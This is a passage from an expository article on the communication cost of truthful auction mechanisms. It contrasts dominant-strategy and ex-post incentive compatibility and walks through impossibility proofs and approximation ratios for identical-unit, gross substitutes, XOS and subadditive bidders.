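To prevent such plans, Bob would have to commit to Ann's price for two units before seeing her first number. But nobody knows yet how many units she will win, so he would have to commit to a price for every quantity. The prices for one, two, three and four units are 2, 5, 11 and 20. Starting from 0, they rise by 2, 3, 6 and 9, which is Bob's valuation in reverse.

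### Why the first message must reveal almost everything

This example shows why one protocol fails, and Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no cleverer protocol avoids the problem. In any dominant-strategy protocol that always finds the best division, some bidder's first message must be almost as long as a full description of their valuation.

Suppose Ann is a bidder whose message in the first round depends on her valuation. Consider two valuations for which she writes different messages, and suppose she would win exactly one unit with either. Her price is roughly what Bob's last unit would add to his value. If Bob wrote the same message whether that unit added 1/2 or 1, he could wait for Ann's message and then act as if it added 1 after one message and 1/2 after the other. Ann would then have no dominant strategy. Bob therefore has to reveal what his last unit is worth in the same round,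 although this number has no effect on who wins what. (For other pairs of Ann's valuations, the proof uses cases in which she wins all but one unit.)

Bob's first message now varies as well, so Ann could react to it. For almost any division of the units, Dobzinski and colleagues construct a valuation for Bob that makes this division best against every valuation in a large family that Ann might have. Each unit up to the quantity he should win adds a lot of value, and each later unit adds much less. Changing only the value of the last unit leaves the division the same but changes Bob's message. If Ann's message left his price open, she could charge him more after one message than after the other, and he would have no dominant strategy. She therefore has to fix his price for that quantity in the first round.

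The same argument works for every quantity from 2 to m − 2, so Ann's first message fixes nearly all of Bob's prices. Anyone who also knew her values for 1, m − 1 and m units could work out her entire valuation. The family contains $2(m+1)^{m-2}$ valuations, and telling them apart takes on the order of m log m bits.

The designer can't avoid this by choosing payments other than VCG. If the empty bundle costs nothing, a rule that finds the best division for every valuation in the class must set each of the relevant prices within 1/(8m) of the VCG price. Ann's values in the family are whole numbers for all quantities below m, so they can still be recovered from prices that differ this little from VCG prices.

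Dominant-strategy protocols therefore require on the order of m log m bits even with two bidders, while an ex-post protocol needs only polynomially many bits in log m. With a million units and the valuations in the proof, the binary search takes fewer than 20,000 bits, and a dominant-strategy protocol takes about 20 million. A sealed VCG auction for these valuations also uses on the order of m log m bits, so adding rounds can reduce communication by at most a constant factor. The result assumes that bidders can read one another's messages.

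### Gross substitutes

The other problem is selling different items to bidders with gross substitutes valuations. VCG can again be run with polynomial communication under the ex-post standard. But Dobzinski and colleagues prove that a dominant-strategy protocol that always maximises welfare requires communication exponential in m, again with only two bidders.

Dobzinski and colleagues reserve two items, a and b, in their proof. Ann values a so highly that she always wins it, and Bob always wins b for the same reason. Bob's value for a is either 0 or 1/2, which is too small to affect the allocation but changes Ann's price. This value has the same role as the value of Bob's last unit in the previous proof. For any set of the remaining items, a suitable additive valuation for Bob makes it best for Ann to win that set. Her first message therefore has to fix Bob's price for each of the $2^{m-2}$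 resulting bundles, which means more than a million prices with 22 items.

Donald Knuth showed in 1974 that the number of matroid rank functions, which are gross substitutes valuations where each item adds either 0 or 1, is doubly exponential in the number of items. Even identifying one of them therefore takes exponentially many bits. If there were only a few possible valuations, a short message might still be enough to fix so many prices.

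The two-bidder conversion still produces dominant strategies under VCG, but announcing the menus takes exponentially many bits. Every valuation Bob might have gives Ann a different menu, so, as Dobzinski points out, VCG's taxation complexity is exponential even though its communication cost is polynomial.

The low-communication protocols for both problems use only part of the menu, so a rival who hasn't committed to the rest can still change it. These results therefore depend much more on requiring the exact best allocation than on the details of gross substitutes. Dobzinski and colleagues chose gross substitutes because it is the largest class in which exact maximisation is easy under the ex-post standard.

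### Almost the best division

For identical units, giving up a small fraction of the welfare avoids most of the extra communication needed to make truthfulness dominant. Dobzinski and colleagues divide the $m$ units into equal blocks of about $εm/n^2$ units, where $n$ is the number of bidders and $ε$ is the fraction of welfare that may be lost. Any leftover units form one smaller block. They then sell the blocks in a sealed-bid VCG auction, so honesty is a dominant strategy, as in the earlier auction with four blocks of items.

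Suppose two bidders, Ann and Bob, compete for a million units, and the auctioneer accepts a 1% loss of welfare. The units are grouped into blocks of 2,500, so each bidder reports 400 values instead of a million. In the best division of the individual units, at least one bidder, say Ann, gets 500,000 or more. Rounding Bob's quantity up to a whole number of blocks takes fewer than 2,500 units from Ann, which is less than 0.5% of hers. Since her last units add the least, she loses less than 0.5% of her value, and Bob is no worse off before payments. The auctioneer chooses the best division into blocks, which yields at least as much welfare as this one, so less than 0.5% of welfare is lost.

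In general, the number of values the bidders report is polynomial in n and 1/ε and doesn't grow with the number of units. With identical units, dominance therefore requires a lot of communication only to obtain the last small fraction of welfare. Blocks work because the units are interchangeable and a bidder who gives up a few of many loses little. With different items, a block may combine one that Ann needs with one that Bob needs. Qiu proved in October 2026 that no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication achieves a good approximation for gross substitutes bidders.

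## How much welfare dominant-strategy auctions can secure

An auctioneer who sells different items can also shorten sealed reports by grouping the items, but this loses far more welfare than grouping identical units. The loss depends on the valuation class, the number of bidders and whether the auctioneer may use randomness. The approximation ratios below are factors above 1, except for two bidders, where they are fractions below 1.

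### Trading communication for welfare

The auctioneer can divide the m items into k blocks and sell the blocks in a sealed VCG auction, as in the earlier auction with four blocks. Each bidder then reports about $2^k$ values. The idea for this maximal-in-range rule comes from the 2004 paper that introduced bundling equilibria.

Using a single division of the items into chunks can reduce welfare. Suppose four items are divided into {a, b} and {c, d}, Ann wants only a, Bob wants only b, and each values their item at 10. Only one of them can get the item they want, so welfare is 10 instead of 20. In *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, Qiu and Weinberg (2024) avoid this by allowing many divisions at once. There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs. If bidders report their values for all six pairs and for the full set,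 the auctioneer can give {a, c} to Ann and {b, d} to Bob, which raises welfare to 20.

A random division puts any k given items into k different chunks with probability at least $e^{-k}$. If k is at least of order log m, a number of divisions exponential in k is therefore enough to separate every set of k items at least once. The length of the reports was already exponential in k, so the extra divisions don't change it much.

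This gives a ratio of order m/k. In the best allocation, at most m/k bidders receive more than k items each. Giving all the items to the bidder who values them most secures at least k/m of those bidders' combined value. The remaining bidders fit into about 2m/k groups, each of which receives at most k items in total. Some division separates the items of the most valuable group, so the auctioneer can give each member what they received in the best allocation. With polynomial communication, k can be a multiple of log m, so the ratio is of order m/log m.

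A better ratio is possible when bidders have no complements. An older rule either gives all the items to one bidder or gives each bidder at most one item. In the best allocation, at most $\sqrt{m}$ bidders receive $\sqrt{m}$ items or more, and selling everything to whichever of them values it most secures at least $1/\sqrt{m}$ of their combined value. If the valuations are subadditive, each of the other bidders who receives a bundle values some item in it at no less than $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the bundle's value. The rule therefore has a ratio of order $\sqrt{m}$, and each bidder reports only $m + 1$ values.

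Qiu and Weinberg lower this to order $\sqrt{m/k}$ by combining it with chunks. With 1,024 items and k = 16, they form 8 buckets of 128 items and divide each bucket into 16 chunks of 8. A bidder can win either all 1,024 items or any combination of chunks from one bucket. As before, the auctioneer allows many random ways of forming the buckets and chunks.

Qiu and Weinberg also show that maximal-in-range rules can't do much better. With $2^k$ bits, the ratio is at least of order m/k for general valuations and $\sqrt{m/(k \log(m/k))}$ for submodular ones. Such limits are usually proved by showing that a list of allocations with a good ratio must contain every way of dividing some smaller set of items among some of the bidders. Finding the best allocation on the list is then at least as hard as exact maximisation for that smaller set. These limits apply only to maximal-in-range rules, so a different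 kind of dominant-strategy mechanism might still have done better.

### The limit for general valuations

In 2022, Dobzinski and colleagues nearly ruled this out for general valuations. They proved that, for any small fixed ε > 0, a dominant-strategy mechanism with a ratio better than $m^{1-4ε}$ needs communication exponential in some power of m. Their theorem assumes that the mechanism is deterministic, charges nothing for the empty bundle and never pays bidders. It also assumes on the order of $m^{2-ε}$ bidders. With ε = 0.1, the theorem rules out ratios better than $m^{0.6}$ without such communication, but it requires on the order of $m^{1.9}$ bidders, which is about half a million for 1,024 items.

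A result like this requires many bidders, because selling all the items as one lot always achieves a ratio of n. Bidders who simply follow the protocol can achieve a ratio of order $\sqrt{m}$, so deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms do much worse than cooperative protocols.

Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether good approximations exist for gross substitutes. Qiu proved that they don't, and the proof also covers XOS and general valuations. The table gives the smallest ratio that a mechanism with $2^γ$ bits could achieve, for γ between log m and m. The mechanism must be deterministic, never pay bidders and never make an honest bidder lose money when the others are honest. The numeric columns give the value of each expression when the auction may use about as many bits as there are items.

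| Class | Lower limit on the ratio | m = 1,024, γ = 10 | m ≈ 1 million, γ = 20 | m ≈ 1 billion, γ = 30 | Best known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General monotone | m/γ | 102 | 52,429 | 36 million | m/γ |
| XOS | $(m/γ)^{1/5}$ | 2.5 | 8.8 | 32 | $\sqrt{m/γ}$ |
| Gross substitutes | $(m/γ)^{1/7}$ | 1.9 | 4.7 | 12 | $\sqrt{m/γ}$ |

These numbers leave out constant factors, so they show only how fast the expressions grow. For gross substitutes, Qiu's proof rules nothing out until $(m/γ)^{1/7}$ reaches 800, which takes more than $10^{20}$ items, so the theorem has little bearing on auctions of realistic size. It does show that no dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal welfare, although an ex-post mechanism can maximise welfare exactly for the same bidders.

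For general valuations, Qiu's limit matches what the mechanism with many divisions into chunks achieves, which is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor. The other two limits are far from what the best known mechanisms achieve. The limit for gross substitutes also applies to the larger class of submodular bidders, and the limit for XOS also applies to the larger class of subadditive bidders.

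### One special bidder in each group

Both proofs start with an auction in which the bidders cooperate but can each send only one message. In the version by Dobzinski and colleagues, there might be 10,000 items and 99 groups of 10,000 bidders. All the groups share a pool of 100 items, and each group also has 100 items that no other group wants.

Each group has an exponentially long list of candidate sets, each containing 100 of the 200 items in the pool and the group's private stock combined. One candidate, the special set, consists of the group's 100 private items. For each candidate, one randomly chosen bidder in the group wants it and values any bundle that contains it at 1. The bidder who wants the special set is the group's special bidder.

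The special sets don't overlap, so the auctioneer could satisfy all 99 special bidders for a welfare of at least 99. Every other candidate uses about half of the pool, so two of them almost certainly overlap, and the auctioneer can satisfy only one bidder with them. Welfare will therefore be close to 1 unless the auctioneer finds the special bidders.

The bidders can't identify themselves because they don't know which candidate is special. They see their group's 200 items but not which of these belong to the pool. Two rounds would solve this problem. In the first, each group would announce its 200 items, and everyone would see that the pool is the items every group named. In the second, each bidder would need only one bit to say whether they want the special set.

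### Why one message is not enough

With only one round, bidders must describe their preferences before they know which candidate matters. This is the Index problem again, except that the answer is spread across the members of a group.

Qiu bounds how much a short message can reveal. Suppose a group has 100 bidders and $2^{30}$ (about a billion) candidate sets. Without any messages, the auctioneer has a 1% chance of guessing the special bidder. If the group's messages total fewer than about 107,000 bits, they reveal on average less than 1/10,000 of a bit about who wants any given candidate set. The special set could be any of the candidates, so the messages raise the auctioneer's chance to at most 2%.

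In general, let η be the number of bidders in each group and λ the number of candidates. If a group's messages total fewer than $λ/η^2$ bits, the auctioneer finds its special bidder with probability at most 2/η. A one-shot algorithm with a ratio better than about η therefore needs at least on the order of $λ/η^2$ bits of communication. Since λ can be $2^γ$, it remains to find how large η can be for a given number of items.

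### Where the exponents come from

The answer depends on how much value non-special bidders can get from parts of a special set. With general valuations, they get nothing from an incomplete set, so candidate sets and the pool need only on the order of γ items each, and η can be of order m/γ.

An XOS bidder, in contrast, values a bundle by how many of its items lie in a single set that the bidder wants. Let each candidate contain α items, chosen at random from the β items that the group can see. Two candidates share $α^2/β$ items on average, and Qiu sets this to γ, the lowest level at which $2^γ$ candidates can all keep their overlaps small. If the auctioneer splits a special set among the η bidders of a group, non-special bidders get a total value of order ηγ from it. The special bidder would get α. For the split to be worth only 1/η as much, α must be about $η^2γ$, so

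$$β = α^2/γ = η^4γ.$$

The pool contains almost all of these β items. To keep its contribution to welfare small, it can hold only a 1/η fraction of all the items. This gives $m = ηβ = η^5γ$, so $η = (m/γ)^{1/5}$.

For gross substitutes, Qiu uses valuations that Maria-Florina Balcan and Nicholas Harvey constructed in 2011. Their construction also lets a designer make each candidate valuable or nearly worthless independently of the others, but β must be of order $α^3/γ^2$ instead of $α^2/γ$. The same calculation then gives $β = η^6γ$ and $η = (m/γ)^{1/7}$. Both exponents therefore depend on the available examples, and better examples could raise them.

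### How rivals force an early commitment

A mechanism with several rounds could look for the special bidders by letting the groups announce their items first. The proof must show that dominance prevents this. Qiu adds one more item, here called the bonus item, which everyone may want. The valuation class also includes every valuation scaled by an enormous range of factors.

The range prevents a short protocol from starting by narrowing down the size of everyone's values. Whatever it asks first, at some point one bidder, say Ann, reveals something about her valuation while each of the others could still value the bonus item at far more or far less than she does.

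Suppose the mechanism always secures at least a tenth of the maximum welfare. Ann values the bonus item at 10 and wants nothing else. Bob values it at either 1,000 or almost nothing, and the other bidders want very little. The mechanism must give Bob the item if he values it at 1,000. If he values it at almost nothing and Ann acts like a bidder who values it at 1, she must win it, and she pays at most 1.

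Suppose Bob would send the same first message whether the bonus item is worth 1,000 to him or almost nothing. He could then choose which value to act on after seeing Ann's message. If she is honest, he could act as if the item were worth 1,000 to him, and she would get nothing. If she instead sends the message of a bidder who values the item at 1, he could act as if it were worth almost nothing to him, and she would earn at least 9. Honesty would then not be a dominant strategy for Ann. So Bob's first message must depend on his value for the bonus item, and the same is true of every bidder other than Ann.

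This exposes Bob to the same kind of plan. As his value for the bonus item rises in tiny steps, his honest message changes at some step. His rivals can treat him well after one of the two messages and badly after the other. Honesty stays dominant only if his honest message guarantees him, whatever his rivals write later, almost as much as he could have gained by sending the other one.

### Turning a mechanism into a one-shot algorithm

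For general valuations, such a guarantee is enough to identify the special bidder. If a special bidder would profit when everyone is honest, their first message must guarantee them a set they want. Two bidders in the same group can't both have this guarantee, because the sets they want almost certainly overlap.

So the auctioneer can stop the mechanism after the first informative round. The auctioneer uses the protocol tree to work out which bidder in each group has a guarantee, and gives that bidder the special set. This calculation may take extremely long, but it needs no more messages. This gives a one-shot algorithm that satisfies a good share of the special bidders whom the mechanism would have satisfied. One-shot algorithms need exponentially long messages to do this, so the mechanism does too.

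Dobzinski and colleagues compared each bidder's messages before and after doubling all of that bidder's values, without using a bonus item. They had to find one scale at which enough special bidders changed their message. Bidders could change at different scales, so the argument lost a factor of order log m. Qiu avoids this loss by comparing all the bidders at the same scale.

With XOS or gross substitutes valuations, a profit is weaker evidence, because a bidder may make a small profit from a few items. Qiu therefore doubles each bidder's value for a few randomly chosen candidates. A short message can't show whether a bidder's value for the special set was doubled, because there are too many candidates to report on.

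Suppose the special set is worth 100 to its special bidder, who wins it for at most 100. A bidder who values it at 200 could imitate the special bidder and earn at least 100, so they must also earn at least 100 by bidding truthfully. By the argument about rivals' reactions, a first message consistent with the doubled value must then guarantee earnings of nearly 100. The special bidder's actual message is usually consistent with a doubled value, so it usually carries the same guarantee.

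The auctioneer then chooses, for each bidder, the strategy with the best guarantee among those that fit the bidder's message, and works out what each bidder would win with these strategies. Each special set goes to a member of its group with probability proportional to the value of that member's winnings. The available items limit the group's total winnings, so the special bidder has a good chance of getting the set. This turns a mechanism with a ratio of η/800 into a one-shot algorithm with a ratio of η/40, which is impossible with short messages.

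Reductions to one-shot algorithms can't close the gap to the best known mechanisms. A one-shot algorithm from 2014 achieves a ratio of about $m^{1/3}$ for subadditive bidders, so this method can't prove a limit higher than that for subadditive bidders or any subclass of them. If the best ratio that dominant-strategy mechanisms can achieve is close to $\sqrt{m}$, as Qiu considers possible, proving it will require other techniques.

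### What randomness means for honesty

The ratios improve greatly if the auctioneer can toss coins. A mechanism is universally dominant-strategy incentive compatible if the auctioneer picks at random from a set of deterministic mechanisms, each of which makes honesty a dominant strategy. Bidders would then want to be honest even if they knew how the coins landed. Truthfulness in expectation is a weaker condition, which requires only that honesty maximise a bidder's average utility over the coin tosses.

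Suppose Ann is the only bidder for an item, and her value is between 0 and 1. The auctioneer asks for her value and secretly draws a number at random from the same range.

| | Universally dominant-strategy | Truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| When Ann wins | Her report is above the number | Her report is above the number |
| What she pays | The number | Half of her report |
| Average utility if her value is v and she reports r | $rv - r^2/2$ | $rv - r^2/2$ |

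The average result is highest at r = v in both versions. Suppose, though, that Ann's value is 0.8 and the number is 0.1. In the first version she pays 0.1, and no other report would have been better. In the second she pays 0.4, but she would have paid only slightly more than 0.05 if she had reported just above 0.1. Honesty is therefore best for her in the second version only if she cares about her average result and doesn't know the number.

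### How much randomised mechanisms achieve

For general valuations, a universally dominant-strategy mechanism from 2006 achieves a ratio of order $\sqrt{m}$ with polynomial communication. Even cooperative bidders can't improve on this by more than a constant factor with polynomial communication. Deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms under the same restriction can't do better than order $m/\log m$. For a million items, the two ratios are 1,000 and about 50,000, ignoring constants. Dobzinski and colleagues were the first to prove that such a gap exists between randomised and deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms.

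The difference is even larger for XOS bidders. Between 2006 and 2021, a series of papers reduced the best randomised ratio from order $\log^2 m$ to order $(\log\log m)^2$. In October 2026, Rubinstein and Singla reduced it to order $\log\log m$, where $\log\log m$ is about 5 for a billion items. Their mechanism handles buyers in random order and chooses at random between posting prices for single items and one price for the whole lot. Any deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication has a ratio of at least order $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$.

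Qiu's XOS auction suggests why randomness helps so much. If the auctioneer knew that each item in a wanted set was worth 1, posting a price of 0.5 per item and letting bidders buy in turn would work well. Bidders would soon use up the pool, but those who aren't special would want only a few of their group's private items, so nearly every special set would go mostly to its special bidder. Truthful bidding would also be a dominant strategy. But the values might be at any scale, so the auctioneer doesn't know what price to post.

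The auctioneer can estimate the scale from a random sample of bidders who can't win anything, as in the obviously strategy-proof mechanism for additive bidders. If a deterministic mechanism always sampled the same bidders, its guarantee would have to hold even when their values were completely unlike everyone else's. A randomised mechanism's guarantee only has to hold on average over the possible samples, so the auction may still produce low welfare in a particular run.

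Truthfulness in expectation gives designers even more freedom, but it doesn't guarantee dominant strategies in an auction with several rounds. Dobzinski and colleagues note that many mechanisms of this kind solve a linear program with the bidders' help and are not dominant-strategy. Some others are dominant-strategy and achieve the best possible ratio in their setting.

### Two submodular bidders

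With two bidders, selling all the items to the higher bidder secures at least 1/2 of the best welfare. Tossing a fair coin for each item does too, if the valuations are submodular. Qiu found a universally dominant-strategy mechanism that secures $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618, with polynomial communication. Before this, nobody knew whether even a randomised ex-post mechanism could beat 1/2 for two submodular bidders.

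The mechanism gives each item for free to Ann with probability 0.382 or to Bob with probability 0.382, and sets it aside with probability 0.236. It then sells the items it set aside in an extended parallel second-price auction, in which bidders report how much each item would add to the value of what they already have. It divides the items at random before anyone reports, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy whatever the division.

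The two steps suit different valuations. If the valuations are additive, the auction gives each remaining item to the bidder who values it more. That bidder receives the item for free with probability 0.382 and wins it in the auction with probability 0.236, so they get it with total probability 0.618.

Now suppose there are 100 items and two bidders, each of whom needs only one item and values any of them at 10. If the auctioneer put all the items in the auction, both bidders would state a value of 10 for every item, and the ties would leave everything unsold. The random division almost certainly gives each bidder an item, which achieves the full welfare of 20.

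For valuations between these extremes, let φ be the mechanism's ratio, and give each bidder a free item with probability $φ^2$. Let Δ measure how much more the free items are worth than in the worst case. This extra value raises welfare directly, but it can also mean that bidders overstate how much they could gain from many items together, which hurts the auction. Qiu shows that welfare is at least

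$$φ \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + \frac{1 - φ - φ^2}{1 + φ}\,Δ,$$

where OPT is the best possible welfare. Choosing φ so that $1 - φ - φ^2 = 0$ removes the effect of Δ and gives 0.618.

### A barrier just below full welfare

Randomness can't make the loss arbitrarily small. Qiu proves that any universally dominant-strategy mechanism that secures 0.9999 of the best welfare needs exponential communication, even for two bidders with weighted matroid rank valuations. (The mechanism must again never pay bidders or make honest bidders lose money.)

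These are simple gross substitutes valuations. Each item has a weight, and only some sets of items are usable together. A bundle is worth the total weight of its heaviest usable subset. For example, a bidder who can use any two items values a bundle at the total weight of its two heaviest items. The usable sets must form a matroid, which means that every subset of a usable set is usable, and that a smaller usable set can always be extended with some item from a larger one and remain usable.

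In the proof, a long string of bits determines Ann's valuation. Bob's valuation singles out one position in the string and a set C containing a tenth of the items. In the cases that matter, their values for the items in C depend on Ann's bit at that position.

| Ann's bit | What each item in C adds for Ann | What it adds for Bob | Who should get C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | Bob |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | Ann |

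In the best allocation, Bob loses C when his own value for it rises, because Ann's value rises more. Suppose Ann's first message doesn't reveal the bit. Two valuable extra items work like the bonus item and force Bob's first message to reveal which of his two valuations he has. Ann can then wait for his message and act as if her bit were 0 when he has the lower value and 1 when he has the higher one.

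Honesty must be Bob's best strategy even against this plan. Weak monotonicity then requires that he receive at least as many items from C when he values them at 2/3 as when he values them at 1/3, unless the mechanism misplaces one of the extra items. The best allocation gives him fewer at 2/3, so the mechanism loses welfare in at least one of the two cases. It can avoid this only if Ann's first message reveals the bit. She doesn't yet know which position matters, so her message has to reveal most of an exponentially long string.

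The barrier is so close to 1 because the guaranteed loss is small relative to total welfare. With m ordinary items, the mechanism loses at least m/30 across the two cases, or m/60 on average, while total welfare can be as high as 22m, mostly because of the extra items.

Qiu reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Pro largely generated this proof after being given a similar one for one-shot algorithms, and that he supplied ideas for extending it to many bidders. The one-shot proof concerns matroid rank valuations with all weights equal to 1. One-shot algorithms can secure about 0.771 of the best welfare for two bidders with these valuations, but securing more than 15/16 by any fixed margin takes exponential communication.

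For two bidders with weighted matroid rank valuations, the best ratio for a universally dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication is therefore between 0.618 and 0.9999. A deterministic ex-post mechanism achieves 1 in this setting. No known deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication secures more than 1/2.

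## Why an impossibility under the weaker notion is the stronger result

Qiu's limits for gross substitutes bidders don't apply to ex-post mechanisms, because VCG achieves full welfare for these bidders with polynomial communication. A limit on ex-post mechanisms would apply to dominant-strategy ones too. Researchers therefore have to prove limits on ex-post mechanisms to show that truthfulness itself lowers welfare. So far, they have found gaps only in restricted settings.

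### Which results carry over

Every dominant-strategy mechanism is also ex-post incentive compatible. Suppose someone proves that no ex-post mechanism with fewer than a million bits guarantees 40% of the best welfare. Then no dominant-strategy mechanism with so few bits can guarantee it either, since it would also be an ex-post mechanism with the same messages and outcomes. Ron and colleagues point out that using the weaker notion makes their impossibility results stronger, as does Dobzinski.

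A construction is a stronger result under the stronger notion. The randomised mechanism by Rubinstein and Singla draws from deterministic mechanisms with dominant strategies, so it also meets the ex-post standard. The short VCG protocols for gross substitutes meet only the ex-post standard, so a designer who needs dominant strategies cannot use them.

The same reasoning applies to valuation classes. Every submodular valuation is XOS, so a mechanism for XOS bidders also works for submodular bidders, with the same incentives and at least the same share of welfare. If no good mechanism exists for submodular bidders, then none exists for XOS bidders either. But a limit proved for XOS bidders may not hold for submodular bidders.

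| A limit proved for | also applies to |
|---|---|
| Ex-post mechanisms | Dominant-strategy mechanisms |
| Submodular bidders | XOS and subadditive bidders |
| Three bidders | Ten bidders, since seven of them might value everything at 0 |
| Universally truthful randomised mechanisms | Deterministic mechanisms |

A limit on truthful mechanisms matters most when bidders who simply follow the protocol could achieve higher welfare. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) proved the first such gap in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*. With polynomial communication, two cooperative XOS bidders can secure 3/4 of the best welfare, but a deterministic truthful mechanism can't secure more than 179/240 (about 0.746).

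The limit of 179/240 (about 0.746) also applies to two subadditive bidders, but it doesn't show a gap there. Even cooperative subadditive bidders can't secure more than 1/2 with polynomial communication, and selling all the items as one lot achieves that truthfully. The limit doesn't show a gap for three XOS bidders either. Cooperative XOS bidders can secure a share of $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which is 3/4 for two bidders but 19/27 (about 0.704) for three, below the limit for truthful mechanisms.

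### A limit that doesn't transfer

An impossibility result for dominant-strategy mechanisms doesn't necessarily hold for ex-post mechanisms. For example, Qiu's proof for gross substitutes depends on rivals who react to a bidder's first message, and the ex-post guarantee doesn't have to hold against such rivals.

Rubinstein and colleagues showed that requiring dominant strategies can by itself make the same rule far harder to carry out. A limit on dominant-strategy mechanisms may therefore reflect the difficulty of protecting bidders from contingent strategies, rather than any difficulty in finding truthful prices.

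Even for submodular bidders, nobody has shown that ex-post mechanisms must do any worse than cooperative protocols.

The choice of notion matters much less when there are two bidders and the class of valuations is rich enough. Dobzinski's conversion turns a short ex-post protocol for two XOS bidders into a dominant-strategy one that is only polynomially longer. So if no dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve a given approximation ratio for two XOS bidders, no ex-post mechanism with polynomial communication can either.

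### Hiding a good division from two XOS bidders

The proof by Assadi and colleagues uses another of Dobzinski's results about menus. Two XOS bidders can announce the menus of a short truthful protocol in one brief message each, so any truthful mechanism with polynomial communication yields a one-round algorithm with the same approximation ratio and polynomially long messages. Because this algorithm doesn't have to be truthful, Assadi and colleagues could ignore incentives and prove a limit on what two bidders can achieve by sending one such message each.

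They start from a construction that Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao and Matthew Weinberg published in 2018. There are 540 items. Each bidder has an exponentially long list of 270-item sets, and values a bundle at the largest number of items it shares with any one set on the list. Ann and Bob also each know a reference set of 270 items, and their reference sets share 180 items. Each of Ann's ordinary sets is random except that it shares 180 items with her reference set, and Bob's ordinary sets are related to his reference set in the same way.

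Because the reference sets overlap so much, one of Ann's ordinary sets and one of Bob's share about 140 items on average. Together they cover about 400 items, just under 3/4 of the total. But the lists may also contain two special sets, one for each bidder, that don't overlap, in which case welfare could be 540. Like the ordinary sets, each special set shares 180 items with its owner's reference set, so the owner can't tell it from the others.

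In one round, the bidders need exponentially long messages to reveal whether the special sets exist, but the auctioneer can find a good allocation without knowing whether they exist. Suppose Ann gets one of her ordinary sets at random, worth 270 to her, and Bob gets the rest. If Bob has a special set, about 150 of its items are left for him. Welfare is then about 420, more than 3/4 of 540.

Assadi and colleagues therefore combine two such constructions on the same items and put special sets in only one, chosen at random. An allocation with high enough welfare would reveal which construction has the special sets, so finding one in a single round requires exponentially long messages.

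The two constructions can't be independent. If they were, one of Ann's ordinary sets from the first construction and one of Bob's from the second would share about 1/4 of the items and together cover about 3/4 of them. The auctioneer could then secure 3/4 of the welfare without learning anything about the special sets. Assadi and colleagues choose the reference sets so that these mixed pairs also overlap more than independent sets would.

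The theorem also covers some randomised mechanisms. A universally truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can't secure noticeably more than 179/240 of the welfare with a probability noticeably above 1/2. It might still secure noticeably more than that on average. A reduction to one-round algorithms can't rule this out for these valuations, because a randomised one-round algorithm already secures 3/4 of the welfare on average for them. Limits based on counting menus also don't apply to mechanisms that are truthful in expectation. For general valuations, Dobzinski found such a mechanism that needs only polynomial communication, although it can present so many menus that naming one takes exponentially many bits.

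The gap of 1/240 is less than half a percent of the best welfare, and the proof requires more than 500 trillion items. The method also can't produce a gap for three XOS bidders. A one-round algorithm for two XOS bidders achieves 23/32, or about 0.719, so no limit proved this way could fall below the 0.704 that three cooperative bidders can achieve.

### One price for two situations

Ron and colleagues found larger gaps by adding single-minded valuations to the class. A single-minded bidder cares about the price of only one bundle, which makes it easier to see how a badly chosen price lowers welfare.

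Suppose there are two bidders, Ann and Bob. Ann gets no value unless she receives every item outside some set H. Bob has an XOS valuation, and all the items together are worth 100 to him. If H is one of the sets he wants, H alone is also worth 100 to him, so both bidders can be satisfied. Otherwise, H is worth almost nothing to him.

Suppose Ann faces the same price p whether or not Bob wants H. If her value is just above p, she buys her bundle. When Bob doesn't want H, welfare is then only about p, although giving him everything would have achieved 100. If her value is just below p, she doesn't buy. When Bob does want H, welfare is at most 100, although about 100 + p was possible. Writing x for p/100, the guaranteed share of the best welfare is at most

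$$\min\left\{x,\; \frac{1}{1+x}\right\}.$$

The first term rises with x and the second falls, so the best price makes them equal. This happens when $x^2 + x = 1$, so x is about 0.618.

To guarantee a larger share, the rule must give Ann different menus whenever Bob's valuations differ in this way. Ron and colleagues construct a long list of sets with small overlaps, and each selection from the list gives one possible valuation for Bob. With a billion items, the list has about $10^{72}$ sets of a million items each, and no two share more than 2,000 items. Every selection needs its own menu, so naming a menu takes about $10^{72}$ bits. Dobzinski's limit on taxation complexity then implies that the auction needs exponential communication. Cooperative bidders with valuations in this class can secure a 3/4 share.

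In the main result there are three bidders, and Bob and Carol have subadditive valuations. Together they can get 100 if the auctioneer divides the items well, but with polynomial communication the auctioneer can't be sure of getting more than about 50 from them. This makes it worse if Ann doesn't buy. Welfare may then be only 50 when 100 + p was possible, so the guaranteed share is at most

$$\min\left\{x,\; \frac{1}{2(1+x)}\right\}.$$

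The two terms are equal when $2x^2 + 2x - 1 = 0$. The positive solution is $x = (\sqrt{3}-1)/2$, or about 0.366.

| Ann's price | Share if she buys and the rest is worthless to Bob and Carol | Share if she doesn't buy, although everyone could have been satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20/100 = 20% | 50/120 = 42% |
| 36.6 | 36.6/100 = 36.6% | 50/136.6 = 36.6% |
| 50 | 50/100 = 50% | 50/150 = 33% |

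If bidders cooperate, they can guarantee half of the optimal welfare. They first say who is single-minded, and the auctioneer considers every choice of which single-minded bidders to satisfy. For each choice, the subadditive bidders divide the remaining items using a protocol that guarantees half of their optimal welfare. A truthful auction that sells all the items as a single lot guarantees 1/3 of the optimal welfare, so the best ratio for truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication lies between 0.333 and 0.366.

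### Where the simple proof fails

The calculation assumes that Ann's price is the same in both situations, so Ron and colleagues have to show that a short truthful protocol can't avoid this. With three bidders, it's possible that neither Bob nor Carol knows Ann's menu. But Dobzinski proved that they can work it out with polynomial communication if the truthful rule has a protocol with polynomial communication and the class of valuations contains all subadditive ones. Ron and colleagues therefore only need to show that any rule with a better ratio would make this menu exponentially hard to find.

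Ron and colleagues first present a simple version of the proof that doesn't work. There are exponentially many ways to split the items into four cells, and in every split Bob and Carol each love one cell. For example, each might value all the items together at 100, the cell they love at 99, and the other three cells together at 1.

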